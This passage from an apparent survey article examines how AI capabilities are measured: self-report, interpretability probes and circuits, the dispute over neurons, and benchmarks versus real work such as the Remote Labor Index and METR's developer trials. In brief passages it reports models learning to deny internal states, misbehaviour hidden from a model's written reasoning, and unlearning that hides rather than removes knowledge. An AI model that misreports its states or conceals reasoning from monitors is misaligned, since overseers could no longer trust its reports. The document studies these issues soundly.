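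Much of the ability seems to be hidden by default. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusal, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Training a single added vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts outside the training set, without increasing false alarms. One vector is too small a change to have created the whole mechanism, so the training seems to have drawn out an ability the model already had more than taught it a new one. Singh and colleagues caution that fine-tuning may give a model a method specific to this task, which would not make its reports more reliable on other subjects.

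### What self-report is worth as evidence of ability

Measurements of self-prediction give a rough idea of how informative a model's answer is. Suppose a model can do 30% of the tasks in some field, and it predicts success on 90% of those tasks and on 70% of the rest. This corresponds to an AUROC of 0.60, better than most of the figures Kaddour and colleagues found. A prediction of success raises the chance that the model can do a task only from 30% to about 36%, while a prediction of failure lowers it to 12.5%. A few real attempts would be much more informative. Self-report is more useful for short questions of a kind on which the model has already proved well calibrated, because people can then use its confidence to decide which answers to check first.

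For internal states the pattern is reversed, and a "yes" is stronger evidence than a "no". If a model detects 20% of injections and gives no false alarms, its "yes" is strong evidence of an injection. But if half of all trials contain an injection, a "no" lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%. Training can also teach a model to deny internal states that its network registers, even when the model has no incentive to misreport.

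Detecting an injected pattern for "bread" is also very different from knowing one's own abilities. These experiments do not test whether a model can tell if it solved a problem by a general method or from memory, or if it has a skill that no prompt has yet brought out. Researchers can use a model's answers to such questions to decide what to test, but they still need to run the tests.

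## What the inside of a network shows about its abilities

Researchers can also look for evidence of an ability in the network itself, mostly in its activations. A probe shows that the activations contain certain information, an intervention shows that the network uses it, and a traced circuit shows how the network gets from a question to an answer.

### Probes, interventions and circuits

To build a probe, researchers run a network on many labelled texts, record its activations and train a simple classifier to predict the labels from them. The most common type multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

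p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training the probe adjusts only w and b, not the network. If the probe is right about new texts, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used three probes to predict whether a user's request needed outside information, whether it needed processing such as a calculation, and whether it would change something in the world, such as by making a booking. In four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probes got all three right for 92.5 to 94.8% of 920 new requests, before the model had written a word. The models did much worse when asked to classify the same requests themselves. But the comparison favoured the probes, which were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while the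 models were given only four examples.

A probe that finds information in a network does not show that the network uses it. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small language models to play tic-tac-toe, then showed them boards that cannot occur in a legal game. Probes could distinguish these boards from legal ones perfectly at every layer examined. The models still responded with ordinary moves, as they did on legal boards, so the information had no visible effect on their play.

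Probes can seem to find knowledge in a network that has learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. A simple precaution is to compare the probe's performance on the trained network with its performance on an untrained one.

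In an intervention, researchers change a network's activations while it is running and observe the effect on its output, as Anthropic did when it injected the concept "bread". They can also silence some units or copy activations from one text to another. Interventions can mislead too. A large change may put the network into a state that no real text would produce, and silencing a unit may have no effect because another part of the network does the same job.

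A circuit is a set of units and connections that a network uses to calculate an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the circuits Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". One path led from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another led straight from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step therefore affects the answer, even though the model never writes it down.

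### How language models add

Arithmetic suits this kind of research because people know exactly how the school method works and can check whether a network uses it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that several open models of the time instead used what the researchers called a "bag of heuristics". The models relied mainly on a small share of their units, each following a partial rule, such as favouring certain answers when the result falls within a certain range. No single rule could solve a sum, but together the rules usually made the right answer the most likely one.

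A year later, Lindsey and colleagues described a more organised method in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced part of the network with 30 million "features", artificial units that approximately reproduce the original calculation and are easier to interpret. They then recorded how individual features responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

When the model adds 36 and 59, one group of features responds to a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and leads to a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another group responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and leads to "the sum ends in 5". The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither path carries a 1, although the model described carrying when asked how it had found the answer.

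These two paths could not add long numbers on their own. The estimate picks out the right number ending in 5 only if it is within five of the true sum. A rough estimate can be that close when the sum is 95, but it would be off by far more for a ten-digit sum. A traced circuit can therefore suggest where a method will stop working, which testers can then check.

The last-digit path is more general than a memorised list of sums. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical observations. One measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 to 39 minutes, so the next number, its end time, was likely to be 45. The feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and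 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is better evidence of a general method than a high score on sums, because the same component performs the same addition in texts that don't resemble an arithmetic test.

Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes another reusable mechanism, an addition module in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. The module represents numbers as positions on circles, like hours on a clock, and also handles sums involving days and months. Some groups of neurons work on the remainder after division by 2 and others on the remainder after division by 5, which together determine the last digit. For example, an odd number that is divisible by 5 must end in 5. The two models may use different methods, or the two research teams may be describing similar methods in different terms.

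### A game board in one network, no law of gravity in another

Some researchers think that networks trained on prediction develop a "world model", an internal representation of the situation behind the data. The best-known evidence comes from the board game Othello, in which players place discs on 64 squares and flip their opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million randomly generated games. The network received only the moves, without the rules or any picture of the board, yet almost all the moves it learned to predict were legal.

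Probes could read from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white, with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with roughly a quarter for an untrained network. The researchers then altered the activations so that, according to the probe, one disc had changed colour. The network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when that board could not arise in a real game. The network was therefore using its internal representation of the board to choose moves.

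In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with a network trained on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. Under Newton's law of gravity, the force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

The researchers trained the network a little further to predict these forces, then used software to find a formula that fitted its predictions. The formula was nothing like Newton's, and different samples of solar systems produced different formulas. If the network had represented orbits in terms of gravity, it should have learned to predict the forces easily and consistently.

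People who stress the Othello result infer that a network can learn to represent whatever produces a sequence by learning to predict the sequence. This supports Ilya Sutskever's view that good prediction requires learning about the world. Vafa and colleagues infer that even excellent prediction is not evidence of such a representation, because a network can rely on rules that work only for its task.

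Both findings can be true. Legal moves in Othello depend on the position of the discs, so they are hard to predict without keeping track of the board, but a planet's next position can be predicted from the shape of its orbit, as astronomers did before Newton. Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello networks and found that, when trained to reconstruct the board, they often produced an incorrect board with the same legal moves as the real one. Such a network may represent only as much of the board as it needs to predict the next move.

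The two teams also used different methods. Li and colleagues read and altered activations, while Vafa and colleagues examined what a network learned from further training. The orbit network might contain information about forces in a form that this training did not use. Both studies used small, specialised networks, so neither establishes what a large language model has learned about the world.

### A look inside models during reinforcement learning

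Nagar and Tan wanted to know whether reinforcement learning teaches models to reason or to make better use of patterns in the prompt. They chose tic-tac-toe because it has only 5,478 legal positions and a program can find the best moves in each. They trained two Qwen2.5 models and one Llama 3.2 model, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and examined them at intervals during training.

Training clearly improved the models' play. Before training, they chose a best move in at most 8% of positions, even when software forced them to answer in the right format. Afterwards, they did so in 27 to 76% of positions, depending on the model and set-up. In positions with at least five legal moves, the best model was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 39.2% for choosing legal moves at random.

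However, the skill was fragile. The best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the prompt showed the board as a grid of characters instead of describing it in words. Rotating or reflecting a board does not change the strategy, but the model chose the corresponding move only about 57% of the time, whether or not it had trained on that group of boards.

The researchers then used probes to see which information was present before and after training. Even before training, they could perfectly read whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. They could only partly read strategic situations, such as the need to block the opponent, and the symmetry group a board belonged to. Training hardly changed these results, but it did change which information dominated the activations. The stage of the game became much more prominent in the middle layers.

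To find where in the network the model chooses its move, the researchers took 100 pairs of very similar boards with different best moves and copied activations from the first board in each pair to the second. Copying them at layer 25 of 28 made the model choose the first board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without copying and 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. Copying at layers 13, 17 or 21 did not change the choice. The middle-layer changes that were most noticeable after training may therefore not determine the move.

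Nagar and Tan conclude that the models improved by making more use of information already explicit in the prompt, without forming new strategic concepts. But some strategic information was readable before training, so the models may instead have learned to act on it, which would be a case of elicitation.

The study would also have missed any threats the models worked out in writing, because the researchers read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the models wrote their reasoning. The researchers tested only seven kinds of information. Larger models with longer training might develop strategic concepts that these models did not.

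### The dispute over individual neurons

All these methods are easier to apply if a network's parts have recognisable functions. Researchers disagree about whether neurons do. Neurons here are the units in the second step of each layer, which processes one position in the text at a time. Anthropic (2023) described the standard view that many neurons each respond to unrelated things. The usual example is a neuron in an old image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

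The leading explanation was "superposition", the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many patterns. Researchers who accepted this stopped interpreting neurons directly. Many trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to convert the activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then studied those features, which only approximate the original network.

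In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence. He now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

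For the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He thinks most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron's job expands step by step. One neuron, for instance, first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

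Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis. The 90% figure depends on how many of a neuron's weaker activations are included and on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages could be said to have one job or two.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion, reports measurements from one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of certain neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so at any moment the model's output depends mostly on a small share of the neurons. A language model that read a short description of a neuron could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random, and a passage about Colorado, for example, is easy to tell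 from random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, also offers support. It examines what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a weaker claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts at different times.

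A network might be hard to understand even if its neurons were readable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. An explanation of a single token in the largest model could therefore have hundreds of thousands of parts, even if each had a clear label. Earlier work by the research organisation Transluce suggests that a particular behaviour may depend on far fewer neurons.

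Other critics doubt that the essay changes much. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' workings, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Hilton's figure does not directly contradict Cammarata's, because someone could know what almost every neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of them together produce a proof.

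### Whether these methods can show that an ability is absent

So far, they cannot do this for a large language model. A failed probe may mean only that the researchers looked for the information in the wrong form. In the first Othello study, linear probes, which use a single weighted sum, misread more than a fifth of the squares when they classified discs as black or white. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the network did hold the information in a simple form. Linear probes worked very well when they instead classified each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent.

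Circuit tracing also leaves much unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They wrote that finding no problem in a model with their methods would probably be only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that it is dangerous. Failing to find an ability is likewise only weak evidence that the model lacks it, since the method could easily miss the circuit responsible.

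Internal evidence is more useful for challenging a claim that a model lacks an ability. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined open models after "unlearning", which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Unlearning lowers a model's score on questions about the subject, but most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it from the network.

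To rule out an ability, researchers would have to account for everything the network could do with any prompt, including mechanisms that stay inactive in all the texts they have examined. The theorems about unwritten reasoning prove that certain networks must fail at certain tasks, but they rely on the network's design, not on what researchers find in its activations.

Two leading research teams have moved away from seeking a complete account of how a network works. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team announced a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now concentrates on work such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning. A monitor that misses some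 cases can still be useful for this, but proving that a model lacks an ability requires a method that misses none.

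## Whether test results carry over to ordinary work

Employers mainly need to know whether a model that does well on tests will also do well at the job. A test has external validity if its results hold outside the test conditions. A benchmark can accurately measure programming skill (construct validity) but poorly predict how useful a model will be to a software company.

Suppose the owner of a small company asks a bookkeeper to sort out last year's accounts without explaining what the finished accounts should include. The relevant records are spread over thousands of emails and files, and the bookkeeper has to question other people to get some of the facts. The owner's standards become clear only when the owner sees the result and objects to something. A wrong tax return can bring a fine. Most benchmarks remove all of these difficulties. They give the model complete instructions and a limited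 set of files, let it work alone, mark the answer by a fixed rule, and deduct only a point for a failure.

Unclear standards alone can make a large difference. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review AI-written solutions that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted, so METR adjusted for this inconsistency. After the adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes. Some broke other code or failed to fix the problem, and others were just badly written. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none of the models could revise its work after criticism, as a human developer normally would. METR therefore treats the result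 as a warning against reading benchmark scores literally, not as a limit on what models can do.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 whole projects of the kind that clients pay for, including product models, animated advertisements, floor plans and games. Most are past work by freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Half the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

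Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The agent receives the brief and the files and is told not to ask questions. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. They forgive a flaw if the professional's version has a similar one. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the agent succeeds.

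At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions and missing parts in 36%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The table shows later results from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and, for the last four models, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

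| Model | Automation rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Manus (at launch) | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3 |

With 240 projects, the 95% interval for Fable 5.2 is about 35% to 48%, so chance cannot explain its lead. Some of the earlier progress came from better elicitation. By mid-2026 the testers gave each agent a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise its work. The jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is harder to explain this way, because both figures come from Anthropic's own comparison.

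In the original study, the evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, which is close to what chance would produce because almost all the work was bad. Two evaluators who each rejected 97% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They reviewed every success, and when they re-judged 50 random projects, they found no work that the evaluators had wrongly rejected. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents improved, so a success rate near 40% probably depends on more close decisions than one near 2%.

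Software cannot yet replace the human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human evaluators' overall verdict on earlier models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, almost three times the rate from human evaluators. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed, which a judge can notice only by opening the 3D file.

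The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It leaves out jobs that require contact with the client or teamwork, open-ended roles, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. These omissions probably make the index easier than freelance work as a whole. But the researchers also left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, which lowers the scores. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to correlate with real usefulness. But they note that its tasks are well defined and self-contained, so even a very high score would not show that AI could take over a whole occupation.

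### METR's trials with software developers

The Remote Labor Index tests agents working alone, but many people use AI to help with their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this use by METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because they defined the tasks before the toss, they could not make AI look productive by splitting one job into several.

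The researchers measured the change in working time as:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

After adjustment for difficulty, tasks took about 19% longer with AI than without it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

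Screen recordings and interviews suggested several causes. The developers expected too much of AI, and they knew their projects so well that it had little to add. The projects were also large, averaging more than a million lines of code, and relied on unwritten knowledge that the models lacked. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, and the models they tested are now old. The study also found that people can misjudge whether AI helps or hinders their own work. That finding depends less on which models were used, but it too comes from only 16 people.

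METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut working time by 18% for developers who had also taken part in the first trial (interval from a 38% decrease to a 9% increase) and by 4% for new recruits (15% decrease to 9% increase). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much time AI saves. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

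If developers keep back tasks on which AI would help, a trial could greatly understate how much time it saves. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would save five hours out of 20, or 25%. If the developer keeps four of those five tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is one hour out of 12, or about 8%. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found some support for this in METR's data. The overall saving was 6%, but it was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially, and they presumably kept back more tasks of that kind.

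Surveys avoid the problem of refusals but rely on people's own estimates. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians from 1.4 to 2 times. Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before, such as building an interactive chart that the project barely needs. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

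By November, METR was testing a design in which nobody has to give up AI. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour result, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. The design measures how much one model improves on another, but not how either compares with working without AI. The task also had a precise goal and an automatic measure of success, so it lacked many of the difficulties of ordinary work.

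### How small error rates add up

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time may seem reliable enough for a long job. But if the job has 100 steps, one mistake ruins it and the errors are independent, the chance of success is:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

To complete 90% of such jobs, the model would have to get about 99.9% of steps right.

Real errors are often not independent. Suppose a model does not understand one job out of 100 and gets every step of it wrong, but gets every step right in the other 99. It gets 99% of steps right on average and completes 99% of the jobs. If it made errors at the same rate but independently, it would complete fewer jobs. GPT-5's results on METR's software tasks suggest that errors cluster, since it always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others of similar length.

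The calculation also assumes that every mistake is final. An agent that notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes leaves an error in only 0.1% of steps, which raises its success rate over 100 steps from 37% to about 90%. But if the agent also spoils 1% of its correct steps while checking them, its success rate falls to about 33%. Some mistakes cannot be repaired, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

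How much checking helps depends on how well an agent recognises its own errors. Kaddour and colleagues found that models were hardly better than chance at telling their successful programming work from their failures. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failed freelance projects to agents that could not check and correct their work, especially in architecture and games. The Center for AI Safety reports better results when a separate agent examines the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision, though it does not say how much better.

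On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success rate does not fall as the time a professional needed rises. This also does not fit a simple model in which every extra step adds the same risk, which predicts more failures on longer projects if they have more steps. Models still fail at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, and complete some digital art that takes people hours. Human working time predicts success fairly well in software, where METR uses it for its time horizons, but not across the index's wider range of work.

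### Overstated abilities or slow adoption

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, and no study has measured an economic effect that grew nearly as fast. The gap may exist because tests overstate what models can do in ordinary work, or because the abilities are real but organisations are slow to adopt AI and change how they work. Organisations that use AI heavily should already be gaining a lot if slow adoption is the main obstacle, but only a little if tests overstate the abilities.

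*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that coding productivity rose after software companies adopted AI tools, but the gains did not fully carry over into software output or employment. The study followed 718 firms through records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, and compared firms that had adopted the tools with those that had not yet done so. With AI agents, code review slowed the work. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

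Slow review can hide a large gain in coding speed. If writing code and reviewing it each take half of the total time, writing the code five times as fast shortens the whole process by only 40%. Firms could remove some of this bottleneck by changing how they organise review. But the larger share of changes needing revision suggests that some AI code is worse than it looks, as METR found when it asked maintainers to review code that had passed its tests.

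An AI company should have fewer obstacles to adopting AI than most companies. METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before (summarised in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The investigation suggests that a heavy user of AI can gain substantially, but it cannot settle whether test scores carry over to ordinary work, because METR measured the gain largely by the new models' test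 scores.

Freelance markets offer a more direct comparison, because a client can adopt AI by using a chatbot instead of hiring someone. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by two researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, of 2.26 million Upwork contracts. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to AI. Qualifications and ratings also became less useful for predicting who would be hired, and hourly rates became more so.

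The effect seems stronger for small and simple jobs. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports in *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) that Upwork's managers acknowledged an effect of AI on contracts worth $500 or less. Entry-level postings fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. The whole market could have fallen for other reasons, so the difference between the two figures is better evidence of AI's effect than either figure alone. *Work at the Frontier*, a November study by OpenAI and Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours in AI-related projects. Both companies have a commercial interest in that result, but it is consistent with clients doing small jobs themselves and paying people for more complicated ones.

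This evidence suggests that the models' ability is real in small, self-contained jobs, where adoption is easy and demand has already fallen. In larger organisations, both explanations seem to be partly right. None of the evidence measures the effect of the newest models, since the data in the Upwork contract study end in March 2026, eight months before Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. As firms move to newer models, records like Chen and Stratton's could help to tell the two explanations apart. If reviewers send back fewer AI-written changes but firms still release no more software, the way work is organised is probably the obstacle. If reviewers keep sending back as many changes while test scores rise, the tests are probably overstating the models' abilities.

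## Why confident claims run ahead of the evidence

People on all sides of the AI debate claim more than their tests support. Sceptics infer from a failure that models cannot do a task, enthusiasts infer a general ability from one good result, and forecasters assume that a trend will continue. Each argument depends on a premise that often goes unstated.

### From failure to inability

The sceptic's argument usually has this form:

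1. The model failed at the task in our tests.
2. If the model could do the task, it would have succeeded in those tests.
3. Therefore, the model cannot do the task.

The weak premise is that an able model would have succeeded. Suppose a model fails at a problem in 100 independent tries. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^100. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest success rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

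p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If a model fails a problem in all n tries, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is roughly 3/n. After 100 failures, the limit is 3%. Even at that rate, the model would have a 95% chance of solving the problem at least once in its next 100 tries, which is good enough if software can check the answers.

The limit also holds only for the prompt, tools and model version in the test. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 multiplied numbers exactly right 14.2% of the time with minimal reasoning and 97.8% of the time with maximal reasoning. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but could not rule out hidden tool use. A tester who used only the minimal setting could have run thousands more trials and still badly underestimated the model.

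A theorem can justify saying that a model "cannot" do something, within the theorem's assumptions. For example, a network with a fixed number of layers must eventually fail to track shuffled cups if it doesn't write out intermediate steps. An exhaustive search for a way to bring out the ability would also justify "cannot", but in practice testers can at most search hard, including by training the model on correct examples.

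A claim that a model can't do a task is also plausible if the model falls short by far more than better elicitation has ever been known to add. GPT-5's improvement in multiplication raised its odds of success about 270-fold. With an equally large improvement, a model that solves a problem once in a million tries would still solve it only about once in 3,700. This is a reason to expect failure, but it doesn't prove the model will fail, because a larger improvement might be possible.

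### From success to general ability

The enthusiast's argument has one more premise:

1. The model passed the test.
2. People who pass this test have a certain skill.
3. Passing shows the same thing about a model as about a person.
4. Therefore, the model has the skill.

Judging a model's abilities by its exam results relies on the weak premise that passing means the same for a model as for a person. Mitchell points out in The Yale Review that tests such as the bar exam are designed for candidates who have not memorised large parts of the internet. Tests can also use one skill as a sign of another because the two go together in people. For example, American students qualify for the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which requires full proofs, partly through the AIME, which requires only numerical answers. In 2025, leading models did about as well as top students on the AIME, but *Proof or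 Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) found that seven of 11 reasoning models scored below 5% on that year's USAMO.

Tests written for models can also give high scores to something that lacks the skill. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests models on questions from recent mathematics papers. One of its benchmarks asks models to prove false statements. A model gets three points for saying that the statement is false and two for saying that it cannot prove it. A program that always gave the second answer would therefore score 66.7%, and no open-weight model scored higher.

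Results on one kind of mathematics may not carry over to another. In September, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 91.5% on MathArena's questions with a single final answer but only 35.8% when it had to write formal proofs in Lean. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower on the final-answer questions but higher in Lean, where it led by only six of 53 problems. Even a skill with a single name may involve more than one ability. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) presents evidence that planning in language models involves two distinct abilities.

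### From trend to forecast

A forecast based on test scores assumes that the trend will continue and that future scores will mean the same as past ones. Such forecasts can overestimate or underestimate progress. Mitchell recalls that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training new radiologists. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra exceeded the "Think Fast" team's median forecast for 2028 within three months.

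Researchers have also disagreed about whether abilities appear too suddenly to forecast. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the dispute. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, where models do no better than chance until they reach a certain size, after which performance rises sharply. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps might come from the choice of measure. A score that counts only fully correct answers can jump even when the probability of each correct token rises smoothly.

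The jump comes from small errors adding up over many steps. The table shows the effect for answers that require ten correct steps, if errors are independent.

| Accuracy per step (%) | Correct ten-step answers (%) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 |
| 65 | 1.3 |
| 80 | 11 |
| 95 | 60 |

Accuracy on each step rises by 15 points from one row to the next, but almost all the improvement in complete answers comes at the end. Both sides can therefore be right about the same model, because its underlying skill improves steadily while its usefulness for the whole task rises abruptly.

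Some model errors occur roughly as if each step had the same, independent chance of going wrong. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) studied how models add long numbers. One common mistake was to carry a 1 when the digits in a column add up to 9, or not to carry when they add up to 10. The sums selected for the test had exactly 15 such columns and were typically about 75 digits long. For several models, the position of the first mistake was close to what a constant, independent chance of error would produce.

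Forecasting is still hard even with this knowledge. On a test of 100 ten-step problems, models with 30% and 50% accuracy per step would both probably score zero, so their scores would show no trend. ADeLe predicts how an existing model will do on new questions, but a developer or regulator may need predictions for a model that does not exist yet.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, address the problem by making the test easier. They show each model part of a worked solution, for instance with half the words hidden, so that even weak models sometimes succeed. They then fit one curve to all the results. In its simplest form, the predicted accuracy is:

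accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(−(aC + bH + c)))

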